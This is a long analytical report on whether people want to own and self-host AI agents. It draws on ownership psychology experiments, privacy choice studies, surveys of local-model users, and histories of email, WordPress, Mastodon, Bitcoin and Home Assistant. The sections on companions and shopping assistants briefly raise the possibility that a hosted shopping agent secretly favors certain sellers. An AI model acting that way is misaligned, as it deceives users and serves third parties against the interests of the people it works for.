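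The experiment closest to ordinary AI use suggests that people are more willing to rely on a model when they have even slight control over its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardized test, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew made mistakes. In one of the studies, a little under half chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with around 70% when they could adjust each one. The share was almost the same whether they could move a forecast by ten percentile points or only two.

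Hosted assistants can easily offer small amounts of control, comparable to the two points in the forecasting study, through a slider for tone, a box for standing instructions or a button to approve each email before it goes out. If people want some control and don't much care how much, a provider can satisfy them without letting them see the agent's base instructions or choose its model. But participants in the forecasting study had no reason to suspect that the model served somebody else. A user who worries that an agent favors certain sellers needs a different kind of control.

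### Companions and shopping assistants

Studies of AI products confirm that people feel ownership of agents that run on a company's computers. One such agent is Replika, an AI companion app. In *Me and my Replika*, Siemon, Strohmann and Islam (2026) analyzed 119,831 reviews of the app for signs of what users thought it let them do, then ran a pilot study and two experiments that varied the companion's design. Design features affected felt ownership only indirectly, by changing what users thought the companion let them do. A setting that nobody notices, or that doesn't seem to change anything, would therefore do little to increase felt ownership. The companion also felt more like the user's own when it seemed intelligent, a factor beyond the three routes to ownership in the original theory.

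If this applies to agents in general, a user who moves from a hosted frontier model to a weaker local one gains control but may lose some feeling of ownership, because the agent seems less clever. Nobody has measured which change is larger.

The feeling of ownership can also make people less aware of the company behind the AI. In interviews for the Community Data Science Collective's *When AI Feels Like a Confidant*, long-term users of AI companions often treated what they had disclosed as something they and the companion held jointly, not merely as data sent to a database. People who think this way have less reason to move their conversations to a machine at home, because they already consider them private.

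People may find an AI somewhat more credible if they name it themselves. In the first of two experiments in *Psychological Ownership as a Boundary Condition in AI Recommendation* (2026), participants imagined shopping online with recommendations from a person, an AI, or an AI that they had named. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ordinary AI 0.94 points less credible than the person, and the named AI 0.69 points less credible. Naming therefore reduced the gap by about a quarter, but it had no significant direct effect on whether people intended to use the system or buy the product.

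Even that result is shaky because the researchers removed participants who had rushed the naming task or typed a meaningless name, which cut the sample from 801 to 710. Only one of the three groups had a naming task. If all 91 exclusions came from that group and the groups started out equal in size, it lost the least attentive third of its members. The remaining members might have rated any assistant more highly.

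In the second experiment, participants who described the appearance, personality and name they wanted for their AI felt more ownership of it than participants with a standard AI. They also found it more credible, but among people who reported a strong feeling of ownership, the customized and standard AIs were about equally credible. *Psychological Ownership as a Boundary Condition in AI Recommendation* concludes that high ownership can make an AI more credible than a human adviser. But the researchers measured ownership only in the two AI groups and compared those groups with each other, so their test of ownership can't support that conclusion.

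If naming and customizing an agent do raise trust, that would weaken the argument that people will want to own their agents because hosted ones may be disloyal. Users would trust a shopping agent more after naming it, even if it still secretly favored certain sellers. People who feel that an agent is theirs may also check it less, and so have less reason to leave.

### Owning the text and owning the agent

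Several experiments have found that people feel less ownership of writing when AI helps with it. These results are about the writing and don't show how people feel about the agent.

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people produce stories of 150 to 200 words. Participants rated their ownership of the story at an average of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the prompt could be as short as three words. The average rose to 3.90 when they had to write a prompt of at least 50 words and to 4.57 when the minimum was 150. Stories they wrote without AI scored 6.29. Ownership therefore stayed well below the level for unaided writing even when the prompt was as long as the story, and still longer prompts did not raise it further in another experiment.

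Effort seems to matter most when people supply the ideas. In the follow-up study *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) made short prompts tiresome to submit. Unless participants wrote more, they had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. They wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership of the result. When the researchers added AI suggestions for what else to include, the prompts grew longer still, but the feeling of ownership didn't increase.

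People also feel more ownership of AI-assisted text when it sounds like them. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked 176 people to write an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. Felt ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Some of the drop may be due to the type of document, since everyone wrote the email without help. When the AI adapted its suggestions to a sample of the participant's own writing, ownership rose by about 0.43 points and people accepted more of the suggested text. Giving the assistant a name and a role did not prevent the drop, though the researchers had chosen the name.

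None of this depends on where the model runs. A letter written from a three-word prompt would presumably feel no more like the user's own if the model ran on a computer in their home. An AI that has learned someone's style can restore part of the feeling of ownership, but a hosted assistant can learn that style as well as a local one.

Over time, users may feel more ownership of an agent but less of what it writes. The effort of teaching an agent for months should make a user feel that it is theirs, but one purpose of the teaching is to make instructions shorter. Once "reply to my aunt" is enough to get a good letter, the user is writing the sort of short prompt that made stories feel least like the participants' own work.

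People also seem willing to give up the feeling of ownership in exchange for help. Joshi and Vogel describe an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, who found that writers felt less ownership when AI did most of the writing but would still accept lower pay to have its help.

### Would the feeling make anyone leave a provider?

None of these experiments gave some people a hosted agent and others the same agent on their own machine. Researchers could run such a test fairly simply by having both groups name and teach their agents for a month, then asking how much they would need to be paid to switch to the other arrangement. Until somebody does this, we can only guess whether feeling that they own an agent leads people to want to host it themselves, and the existing evidence is mixed.

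Attachment to an agent could easily keep people with its provider. Users who have named a ChatGPT agent, corrected it for a year and come to rely on its judgment have taken every route to psychological ownership without downloading anything. Economic theory predicts that they will care more about holding the agent's memory as they put more into it. Psychological research suggests that they may also just want to keep the agent they have, where it is. A provider that offers extensive customization could therefore reduce demand for self-hosting while making it harder for users to leave.

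A feeling of ownership gives users a reason to leave when the provider interferes with what they have shaped, which may be why they can react so strongly when a company alters an AI companion. But to leave, they need a replacement that keeps the part of the agent they are attached to. Text files and a different model may be enough to keep the name, the instructions and the shared history. Keeping the way a particular model talks requires its weights, which users can't get if the model is closed. The experiments treat an agent as one thing, so their results don't distinguish between these cases.

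The endowment effect also suggests that many people will stay with whatever they have first. In experiments with mugs, owners asked about twice what buyers would pay. Someone with a working agent on a Mac Mini may likewise want far more money to give it up than a ChatGPT user would pay to get one. Both would then keep what they have, even though they might have made the same choice if they had started with neither. Since most users started with a hosted assistant, this attachment mostly helps the companies that host them.

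## Surveys and choice experiments on privacy, location and price

A hosted assistant receives everything its users type, so privacy is an obvious reason to run one at home. Most users say they worry about privacy, but few have paid for more of it, and most people choose money over privacy in experiments that offer the choice. Surveys rarely cover where people want the model to run, so we mostly have to infer the demand for local AI from answers about human reviewers, advertising and training data.

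### How a choice experiment puts a price on privacy

Few people could say offhand how much they would pay each month to keep others from reading their chats. Researchers can estimate this indirectly with a discrete-choice experiment, in which people see pairs of invented products and choose one from each pair. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports one such experiment with 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants.

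Each respondent made six choices. Each time, they saw two hypothetical subscription plans and could pick one of them or neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

Zou's model gives each plan a score, V, which adds up the effects of its features and its price. People usually choose the plan with the higher score, but not always, because their choices also have a random part. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B is

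P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

A computer then finds the weights for price and features that best fit the choices people made. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of one dollar gives the feature's value in dollars.

For example, suppose each extra dollar a month lowers a plan's score by 0.04, and human review lowers it by 0.448. Human review then lowers the score as much as adding $11.20 to the monthly price, since 0.448/0.04 = 11.2. If two plans cost the same and differ only in human review, the formula predicts that 61% of people will choose the one without it. If the plan with human review is $11.20 cheaper, the predicted split is 50–50. These weights are invented, but they roughly match Zou's results, in which human review changed the chance of choosing a plan by 11.6 percentage points and each dollar changed it by about one.

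The result is an average, so it doesn't show how many people care. Everyone might value the feature at about $11, or a fifth of people might value it at $56 and the rest at nothing. Far more people would be willing to go to some trouble for privacy in the second case, which matters a lot for predicting who will host their own AI.

### Human readers, advertising and training

Respondents valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and stopping the company from training on their conversations at $2.97. Avoiding human review was worth $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive. Avoiding training was worth $4.35 for highly sensitive tasks and $2.42 for tasks that weren't.

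Zou did not offer local processing as an option. A local model would provide all three features, whose values add up to $20.63 a month. But respondents had to assume every promise would be kept, so a hosted plan promising the same features would have been worth just as much in this experiment. The $20.63 is therefore the value of privacy and freedom from advertising, however people get them.

Running your own agent with a hosted model doesn't guarantee the feature that people valued most. As in the dentist example, the model's provider still receives the data and sets the rules on whether anyone at the company may read it.

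More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves because they lack information. Respondents who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more of the five protective tools, such as temporary chats, than those who didn't, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools.

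This comparison understates how strongly concern is linked to tool use. People either know the policy or don't, while their concern can vary by several points. A two-point difference in concern was associated with as many extra tools as knowing the policy. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who opens the settings to delete their history may learn about the training policy there.

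Zou works for Profound, a company that presents the study on its website as its own research, so the study isn't independent academic work. The respondents came from an online panel and may therefore be more comfortable with technology than other AI users.

### When the choice has a cost

Nobody paid anything in Zou's experiment, and people who won't have to pay may give price too little weight. Zou calculates all three dollar values by dividing by the price weight, so this would inflate them by the same proportion. Human review would still matter nearly four times as much as training, but the $11.20 might be too high. Researchers call the tendency to overstate what one would pay "hypothetical bias".

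Ul Haque and Khan (2025), in *Investigating Users' Decision-making for Data Privacy Controls*, tried to avoid this problem with a lottery. They told 265 Americans that they could win a smart security camera or a smart light bulb, depending on their group. Participants chose in advance whether they would also receive a year of a premium privacy plan or a cash sum of about $10, $20 or $30 if they won. The plan would let them delete stored data, stop the manufacturer from sharing it, and limit its use to running the device. Participants didn't know when they chose that winners would receive only cash.

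About 26% picked the privacy plan, 66% picked the cash, and the rest stayed out of the lottery. Even among those who could win a camera, only 36% chose the privacy plan. Spread over a year, the cash was worth between 83 cents and $2.50 a month, far below Zou's $11.20.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a camera differs from an assistant and the plan made no promise about human reviewers. Still, people probably feel more strongly about a camera in their living room than about most of what they type into ChatGPT. If most people won't give up $2.50 a month for control over the camera's recordings, it would be surprising if most assistant users actually paid $11.20.

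An experiment at MIT tested how small amounts of effort, as well as money, affect privacy choices. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026, first version 2017), Athey, Catalini and colleagues used a project that gave undergraduates Bitcoin and had them choose a digital wallet. Stanford News' *Pizza over privacy?* (2017) reports that 3,108 students took part. The order of the four wallets on the sign-up page influenced many students' choices, even when those choices conflicted with their stated privacy preferences. Students who said they cared more about privacy behaved essentially like those who said they cared less.

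The researchers also offered one group a free pizza in return for three friends' email addresses, and an overwhelming majority accepted. This is the best-known part of the study, but it measured how well students protected their friends' privacy, which they may value less than their own. In a more relevant test, the researchers offered students an extra encryption step during setup. About half the students started it, but only about a quarter of the whole group finished.

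Setting up a local agent takes much longer than that. If three-quarters of MIT students won't complete one reassuring step, most people probably won't spend a weekend on OpenClaw for privacy alone. But the quarter who finished did go to some trouble for a sense of security, even though the encryption would not have made their later transactions safer.

Athey doesn't think people are lying when they say they care about privacy. She suggested to Stanford News that they feel they lack "meaningful choices", because the big email providers, for example, have similar privacy policies and switching wouldn't gain them much. If she's right, people seldom act partly because their options are poor, and a local model as easy to use as ChatGPT would attract more people than past behavior implies. But the students could choose between wallets with different privacy features, and many still took whichever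 was listed first.

Athey and colleagues also found that giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't stop them from acting against their stated preferences. This is better evidence about the effect of information than Zou's, because the researchers varied what the students saw, while Zou only compared people who already knew the policy with people who didn't. Telling users what happens to their chats will therefore probably do less than Zou expects, unless it comes with an option that takes almost no effort.

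### Does it matter where the model runs?

The term "on-device AI" is misleading in polls because it can mean AI features on phones in general, such as image generators and writing tools. EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay* reports a 2025 CNET survey about such features, in which only 3% of smartphone owners would pay extra for them, down from 6% the previous September. The share who worried about privacy when using AI on a phone rose from 34% to 41%. The survey didn't measure whether people would pay to keep their data on the phone.

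People were somewhat more willing to pay when asked about a specific improvement. In the same survey, 15% of iPhone owners said they would pay a monthly fee for a "smarter Siri". The question didn't specify where the assistant would run, and they seem to have been thinking about what it could do for them.

In another poll, by YouGov for ZDNET and Aberdeen Research, 71% of American adults said they wouldn't pay extra for AI assistant features. According to EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns*, 31% would drop a product if they couldn't turn those features off. These people want control, but an off switch in a hosted product would satisfy them.

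Choice experiments have mostly left out location too. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes a survey of 833 Japanese adults who chose between assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, cost and energy use. Transparency, meaning clear explanations of how the assistant reached its decisions, had the greatest effect. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2026) is a larger planned experiment with about 5,000 American adults. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their designs in advance, lists the assistants' features as provider, performance, usage limits and price. The options include a government-branded assistant but not a model that runs at home.

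*Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, reports the main experiment that did vary location. Bozkir and Kasneci asked 1,036 people living in Germany to imagine owning a headset with a voice assistant. Each participant read one of 12 versions at random, which combined two kinds of headset (mixed reality or virtual reality), two kinds of assistant (simple voice commands or generative AI) and three locations for processing speech. A single sentence told them that processing happened inside the headset, on their own server, or in the cloud of the company providing the assistant.

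Location had no significant effect on acceptance or concern, although Bozkir and Kasneci had expected people to accept the cloud version less readily. On a five-point scale, average concern about security and privacy was 3.64 for the headset, 3.67 for the user's own server and 3.76 for the cloud. Average intention to use the product was 2.81, 2.89 and 2.77, respectively.

This result can rule out a large effect but not a small one. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 345 people. Given how widely their answers varied, the true increase in concern from the headset to the cloud could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about a quarter of a point.

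The experiment also can't show which location people would choose, because each participant read about only one. Someone who reads that a company will process their speech in its cloud may not be concerned, because most voice assistants work that way. The same person might well prefer local processing if offered both at the same price. The questions about concern also covered the headset as a whole, including whether strangers might gain access to it. A device that records its wearer's surroundings raises that worry wherever it processes speech.

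Bozkir and Kasneci suggest that the participants may have felt "digital resignation", meaning they had given up on controlling what companies do with their data. They also point to earlier research on augmented-reality glasses, in which people worried more about other humans seeing their data than about which computer handled it. Zou's respondents had the same priority. If people fear human readers, a sentence about which computer processes their speech doesn't address that fear unless they work out for themselves who could access the speech there.

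### What people who run local models report

In *AI is from the devil*, published in 2025, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues asked people who use local models why they do. Of the 422 people surveyed, 138 used only hosted services, 122 used both hosted and local AI, 41 used only local AI, and 121 used neither. Participants could give several reasons for sometimes or always preferring a local model.

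| Reason for using a local model | People who use both | People who use only local AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 59% | 54% |
| Privacy | 50% | 54% |
| Performance | 36% | 44% |
| Price | 33% | 24% |

Availability was the most common reason among people who used both, and it has little to do with companies reading chats. In the 21 countries with the most respondents in the screening survey, local use was more common where internet connections were slower. People with unreliable connections may want a model that works offline, but would presumably be just as happy with a better connection. Privacy was close behind, though Zufferey and colleagues note that fewer people might have mentioned it if the survey hadn't listed it as an answer.

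People who used both kinds of AI shared more personal information with hosted services than people who used only hosted ones. For example, 54% of the hosted-only group had never told a hosted service anything about their mental health, compared with 20% of those who used both. For religion, the figures were 62% and 30%. People who used both were also more likely to use hosted services every day (more than 70%, compared with about 42% of the hosted-only group), and 40% of them used hosted services for emotional support.

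So most of these local-model users weren't using the models to keep sensitive topics from companies. Zufferey and colleagues think they may be enthusiasts who try every kind of AI and use all of it more. Having a local model doesn't seem to replace much sharing with companies, though it doesn't make people share more either. A survey respondent who says they use local AI for privacy may still tell ChatGPT about their depression.

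In the first screening survey of 1,993 people, 36% of hosted-service users said they also ran their own local AI, and 60% of all respondents in South Africa said they used both. These figures are hard to believe because local AI took some skill to install. The survey defined a local model as one that runs locally without cloud storage, but some respondents may still have counted the ChatGPT app on their phone. If so, the group who "used both" includes some heavy ChatGPT users, which would also explain why the group shared so much with hosted services.

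The people who avoided AI were more worried about privacy than those who used it, but privacy was seldom their reason for avoiding it. When asked why, 65% said they had no need or opportunity to use it, and only 10% mentioned a lack of trust. A local model would do little to attract people who have no use for an assistant.

### Laws and known risks

People may not need to control an AI system themselves if they believe somebody else is controlling it properly. Gutmann, Brandimarte and colleagues tested this with 1,734 people in the United States and several European countries (*Privacy concerns and willingness to adopt AI products*, 2025). *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products* (Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues, 2026), a presentation of the same experiment, describes the imaginary product as Smart-Scan, an app that reads its users' email to help them write. An AI agent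 with access to a mailbox needs the same kind of trust as Smart-Scan.

Participants were more likely to adopt the app under a stricter privacy law. Neither making the privacy risks more prominent nor changing whether the app was installed by default had an effect. The law's effect suggests that regulation and self-hosting are partly substitutes. Someone who wouldn't let a lightly regulated company read their email might allow it under stronger rules, and would then have less reason to run an agent at home.

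The result for defaults is less convincing. At MIT, changing only the order of the wallets affected what students chose, but those students were setting up an account they would use and probably wanted to finish the form quickly. In a survey about an imaginary app, rejecting the default takes no more effort than accepting it, so the survey experiment may have removed what makes defaults powerful. Most new AI users will encounter a hosted assistant first, and the survey experiment gives no evidence that they will look for alternatives.

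Uncertainty about a risk also seems to put people off more than the risk itself. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 participants could earn about 30 cents extra by giving personal data to a shopping AI. If the data leaked, a seller would use it to raise a later price by 60 cents. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

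When participants knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, about half used the AI, the same share as in the comparison group. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 42% used it if it needed data about their preferences and 34% if it needed their age, gender and income, compared with 56% in the comparison group. The gap between 42% and 56% was barely statistically significant, but the gap between 34% and 56% was much firmer.

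This matters for hosted assistants because users never learn the odds that an employee will read their chats or that a hacker will steal them. Some might switch to a local model to escape the uncertainty, but an audit that gave them a credible estimate of those odds might reassure them just as well.

Erlei and colleagues also let participants bid for a label that would protect them from a leak in a second round. Those who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins, although avoiding the leak could be worth at most 15 coins to them. Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for certainty about privacy. But bids were about as high in the comparison group, where the purchase only removed a random surcharge. Participants could also bid anything from 0 to 30, so those who weren't sure what to offer may have settled near the middle. The bids are therefore weak evidence that anyone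 wanted privacy itself.

### Is "local" what people want?

For most people in these studies, running AI locally seems to be one way to keep other people from reading their data, to have an assistant that works offline, or to stop wondering what happens to their data. Only offline use requires a local model. A hosted service can promise that no human will review users' data, a law can penalize breaking that promise, and confidential inference is designed to prevent even the operator from seeing the data.

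The other means are also cheaper. By Zou's figures, all three features together are worth $20.63 a month to people, or about $26 for highly sensitive tasks, and people would probably pay less with their own money. The $6,000 laptop from the earlier example costs $125 a month over four years. Someone who already owns a suitable computer only has to consider upkeep, but at $20 an hour, $20.63 covers about an hour of upkeep a month.

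A minority may care much more than these averages suggest. Zou's most concerned respondents valued avoiding human review at more than $15 a month and avoiding training at nearly $7. Even these people might be content with a hosted plan they trusted. Those who don't trust any company's promises have a stronger reason to run a model locally, because a model on an offline machine can't send their chats to anyone.

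An experiment could measure this distrust by offering a hosted plan and a local one with the same price, capability and privacy promises. If people preferred the local plan, researchers could raise its price until they switched to the hosted one. The price difference would show how much people would pay to avoid relying on the provider's promises. Better terms from a hosted service can't satisfy this part of the demand for privacy.

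## What happened when people could host other software themselves

In surveys and experiments about AI, people mostly imagine a choice. With older technologies, they have actually made similar choices and lived with the results for years. They could rent time on a shared computer or buy their own, use Gmail or run a mail server, and leave bitcoin with an exchange or hold it themselves. Few ran a server, but a great many were glad to own things that needed little upkeep.

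### Marlinspike's claim

In *My first impressions of web3* (2022), Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the messaging app Signal, wrote, "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will." He was criticizing "web3", an attempt to rebuild online services around blockchains (public records that many computers keep jointly). Servers are computers that answer requests from other computers, usually day and night, and in his view even programmers and software companies would rather have someone else run them.

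He also thought hosted services would keep improving faster than self-hosted ones. A company that controls a whole service can change it at will, while people who run thousands of separate servers must first agree on a standard. Email was still unencrypted after more than 30 years, but WhatsApp went from no encryption to full end-to-end encryption in a year. People who run their own server may therefore do more work and still get a worse product.

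People who host their own software may not get much independence. Marlinspike could run his own mail server, but Gmail would be at the other end of nearly every message, so Google would have a copy anyway.

### From shared computers to personal ones

The personal computer is the best counterexample. In the 1960s and 1970s, few people could afford their own computer, so many users shared one through time-sharing. They typed at terminals connected to a central machine, which switched between their jobs so quickly that each user seemed to have it to themselves. Commercial operators charged for use and decided which programs to offer.

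The microprocessor made a small computer cheap enough to own. The Altair kit of 1975 appealed to hobbyists, much as OpenClaw did in early 2026. The Apple II arrived ready to use in 1977, and VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, followed in 1979. A manager with VisiCalc could recalculate a budget twenty times in an afternoon without paying for each run or waiting for the computer department. The US Census Bureau found that 8% of households had a computer in 1984 and 51% did in 2000. More than 90% have one now, counting smartphones.

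Personal computers sat idle for most of the day, as a local model would in most homes, but falling chip prices made the waste affordable. Owners also didn't have to run a server, so they could switch the computer off at night without affecting anyone else. Apple and Microsoft eventually took over much of the upkeep through automatic updates. Many owners have since moved their files and mail back onto other companies' computers.

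### Email

Email started with many independent servers and became more concentrated. Organizations originally ran their own servers, and most individuals got a mailbox from an employer, a university or an internet provider. Researchers count domains (the part of an address after the @) rather than people, so the available figures mostly show what organizations did.

Each domain has a public record naming the server that receives its mail, but the name can mislead about who runs the server. The record for gsipartners.com pointed to "mailhost.gsipartners.com", which looks like the company's own machine but was Google's. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) therefore checked each server's security certificate first, then how it identified itself when another computer connected, and used the name in the record only as a last resort.

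*Who's Got Your Mail?*, a UC San Diego study, followed 93,538 domains that stayed among the million most popular from 2017 to 2021. The share running their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, while Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%. More than a quarter of the domains that gave up self-hosting went to Google or Microsoft, according to the university's summary of the research. In a random sample of 580,537 .com domains, 1,836 (0.3%) ran their own mail server in 2021.

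A newer count shows the same trend at a much higher level. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) found that 44.6% of popular domains with mail ran their own server in 2016 and 22.4% did in July 2026. Google and Microsoft together handled mail for 38.6% of them in 2026. Berezin classified domains by server name, so one like gsipartners.com would count as self-hosted. The list of popular domains also changed in 2022, which may account for some of the fall.

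Smaller domains depend less on the two largest providers. DNSArchive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026), which covers 30 million domains, puts about three-quarters of the market outside those two, probably because many small businesses get email bundled with their website. Most of them still rely on a smaller company to run their email.

Running a mail server is hard partly because other people's servers have to accept its messages. Home internet connections often have changing addresses. *Serverless Electronic Mail* (2020) notes that such addresses can't reliably receive mail and that other servers distrust mail sent from them. In a comment on Berezin's article, a reader who runs mail servers for his family complained that Google usually marks his messages as spam and Hotmail says he is on a block list. Skill and effort can't fully solve this problem, because the big providers decide which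 senders to trust.

### WordPress

WordPress is free, open-source website-building software that anyone can install on their own machine. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of WordPress* (2026) found it on 41.9% of all websites in May. According to Search Engine Journal's *WordPress Market Share Declines For Six Months In A Row* (2026), it had 43.6% in January 2025. GravityKit (2026), which sells WordPress add-ons, puts the share at 30.36% for October 2026, based on a different set of sites.

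These figures count sites that use the software, wherever it runs. Most owners rent space from a hosting company. WebPros' *WordPress by the Numbers* (2026) counts more than 1,100 hosts competing for WordPress sites, although a small group has a large share. WebPros, which sells software to hosts, says customers increasingly expect hosts to also manage their sites. Even WordPress.org, the project's own website, recommends paid hosting to beginners. Otto42's *Changeset 14853* (2026), an April edit to its hosting page, advertises a host with a "1-click installer".

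Site owners still hold their site's contents and usually its domain name, and can take both to another host that runs the same software. WebPros describes a tool that imports a site from a rival host with little manual work. The closest equivalent in AI is an agent that people run themselves using a rented open-weight model.

Many owners do little maintenance. WebPros found no dedicated security add-on on 81% of WordPress sites, although some of their hosts may provide other protection. Yet 92.1% of sites ran version 6, first released in 2022, so people or automatic systems are installing updates. Owners who use open-source software and choose their own host can still depend on a server they don't control for those updates. Search Engine Journal reported that during a dispute with the hosting company WP Engine, WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg temporarily stopped tens of thousands of its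 customers from updating their sites.

### Mastodon

Mastodon is a social network made up of independently run servers. Users of one server can follow people on the others, and anyone can start a server with its own rules. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many users wanted to leave, and more than a million people signed up for Mastodon in about two weeks.

Bin Zia, He and colleagues (2023), in *Flocking to Mastodon*, traced 136,009 Twitter users to 2,879 Mastodon servers. About 96% of them were on the largest quarter of the servers, and the flagship, mastodon.social, received the most. About 13% of servers had only one user. If that share applies to all 2,879 servers, about 380 people, or 0.3% of those who moved, had a server to themselves.

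The 96% figure makes Mastodon look more centralized than it was. A quarter of 2,879 servers is about 720, which is many more independent operators than the two companies that dominate email for popular domains. Bin Zia and colleagues also found that 4% of users had switched servers, often from a general server to one about a particular subject, such as history or AI. Most newcomers probably chose less carefully. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) reports that people from commercial networks tend to join the largest server instinctively.

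Volunteers ran many of the other servers, and reliability suffered. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019), a study from before the Twitter exodus, found that 11% of servers were unavailable for half the measurement period. Many supposedly independent servers also rented machines from the same few hosting companies, so a failure at one company could take down several servers.

Fortune (2023) reported that downloads of the Mastodon app had collapsed by February 2023. On average, only 6% of the people that users who moved to Mastodon had followed on Twitter moved too, so for most users Mastodon couldn't replace Twitter.

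### Bitcoin

People can hold bitcoin without running a server. Whoever has the private key, a secret number short enough to write on a slip of paper, can spend the coins. But nobody can reset a lost key, so many people leave their coins with an exchange, which holds the keys and owes them a balance.

In November 2022 FTX, one of the largest exchanges, went bankrupt with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. People who held their own keys avoided that loss. The analytics firm Glassnode estimates that exchanges held roughly a sixth of all bitcoin in early 2020 and roughly an eighth at the end of 2022. Most of that decline came before FTX failed, so the bankruptcy, though a strong argument for holding one's own keys, didn't start the move away from exchanges. Not all the bitcoin held off exchanges was in its owners' hands, because funds and professional custodians held some of it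 and the keys to some were lost.

Since January 2024, Americans have also been able to buy exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin for them. Within a year, these funds held more than a million bitcoins, about a twentieth of the total. Many people evidently still wanted someone else to hold the keys, even after FTX collapsed.

People who keep their own keys may still depend on companies. Marlinspike examined wallets for Ethereum, another blockchain. The popular wallet MetaMask stores the keys on the user's device but gets the balance and the list of items owned from outside companies. Marlinspike had made an NFT, a blockchain record of who owns a digital item. When the marketplace OpenSea removed the NFT from its site, it also disappeared from his wallet, although the blockchain record hadn't changed. Someone who runs OpenClaw with a hosted model is in a similar position, because they keep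 the passwords at home but need a model that runs on a company's servers.

### Home Assistant

Home Assistant is open-source software that controls lights, heating and other devices from a computer in the home. It is the closest of the six cases to running a local agent, because the computer has to stay on all day and the main alternative is a manufacturer's cloud service.

Use of Home Assistant has grown quickly from a low base. In November 2021, Home Assistant (2021) counted 100,000 installations whose users had agreed to report their use, and estimated that the true total was four to five times higher. Open Home Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimated 2.28 million homes, up 28% in a year. The foundation, which owns the project, multiplied the number of reporting installations by four to get that total. Nobody knows the right multiplier, so the growth is more certain than the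 total. If the estimate is right, about one household in a thousand worldwide uses Home Assistant. The share is higher among households with smart devices.

*Anonymous and open to all* (Schulz and Bostan, 2026) surveyed 8,616 users. Of those who had chosen Home Assistant, 89.3% gave local control as a reason, 84.0% its open-source code and 81.7% customization. Among the main users, 78.3% worked or studied in technology or engineering. The survey took more than 40 minutes on average, so it mostly reached enthusiasts. Casual users may care less about control.

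One person usually sets up and maintains the system, and everyone else in the home lives with it. In the survey, 94.4% of these maintainers were men. Schulz and Bostan cite earlier research in which other members of the household felt that the person managing the devices was watching them. A shared agent at home could cause the same problem. It might keep a couple's conversations with it private from a company but let one partner read the other's.

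### The cases compared

| Case | What people could own | What moved them | How many did | Who ran it for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | The whole machine | Falling prices, useful programs, no charge per use | 8% of US households in 1984, 51% in 2000, over 90% now with smartphones | Employers, then Apple and Microsoft through updates |
| Email | A mail server | At first, organizations had to run their own | Most organizations early on; 11.7% of stable popular domains in 2017 and 7.9% in 2021 | Google, Microsoft and web hosts |
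| WordPress | The site's contents and a copy of the software | Free software, choice of host | 43.6% of websites in January 2025, 41.9% in May 2026, mostly on rented machines | Over 1,100 hosting companies |
| Mastodon | A server with its own rules | Twitter's change of owner | About 0.3% of those who moved in 2022 had their own server | Volunteers and the Mastodon organization |
| Bitcoin | The keys | Fear that an exchange might fail | Unknown; about five-sixths of coins were off exchanges in early 2020 and seven-eighths in late 2022 | Exchanges, custodians and funds |
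| Home Assistant | The software, its data and the computer | Local control, customization | About 0.4–0.5 million homes in 2021, 2.28 million in 2025 | One person in each household |

The shares measure different things, so they can't be ranked. But in every case where the figures show who ran a server, only a minority did, and among individuals that minority was usually tiny. Marlinspike was right that most people don't want to run their own servers, though his claim that they never will is harder to defend.

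### Control without the chores

Marlinspike's critics mostly thought his claim that people don't want to run their own servers was too sweeping. The simplest objection is the title of Staltz's reply, *Some people want to run their own servers*. Forget, in *Unpacking Moxie's "People don't want to run their own servers"*, agreed that home servers are very challenging for non-technical people, but argued that people were already running them in some ways. A commenter in *Web3*, a discussion on the Spritely Institute's forum, wrote that people will gladly run servers but don't want to administer them.

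The last reply fits the evidence best. Most homes with broadband have a router that runs all day, and few people think of it as a computer they administer. If a home agent needed as little attention as a router, the history of mail servers would be a poor guide to how many people would want one.

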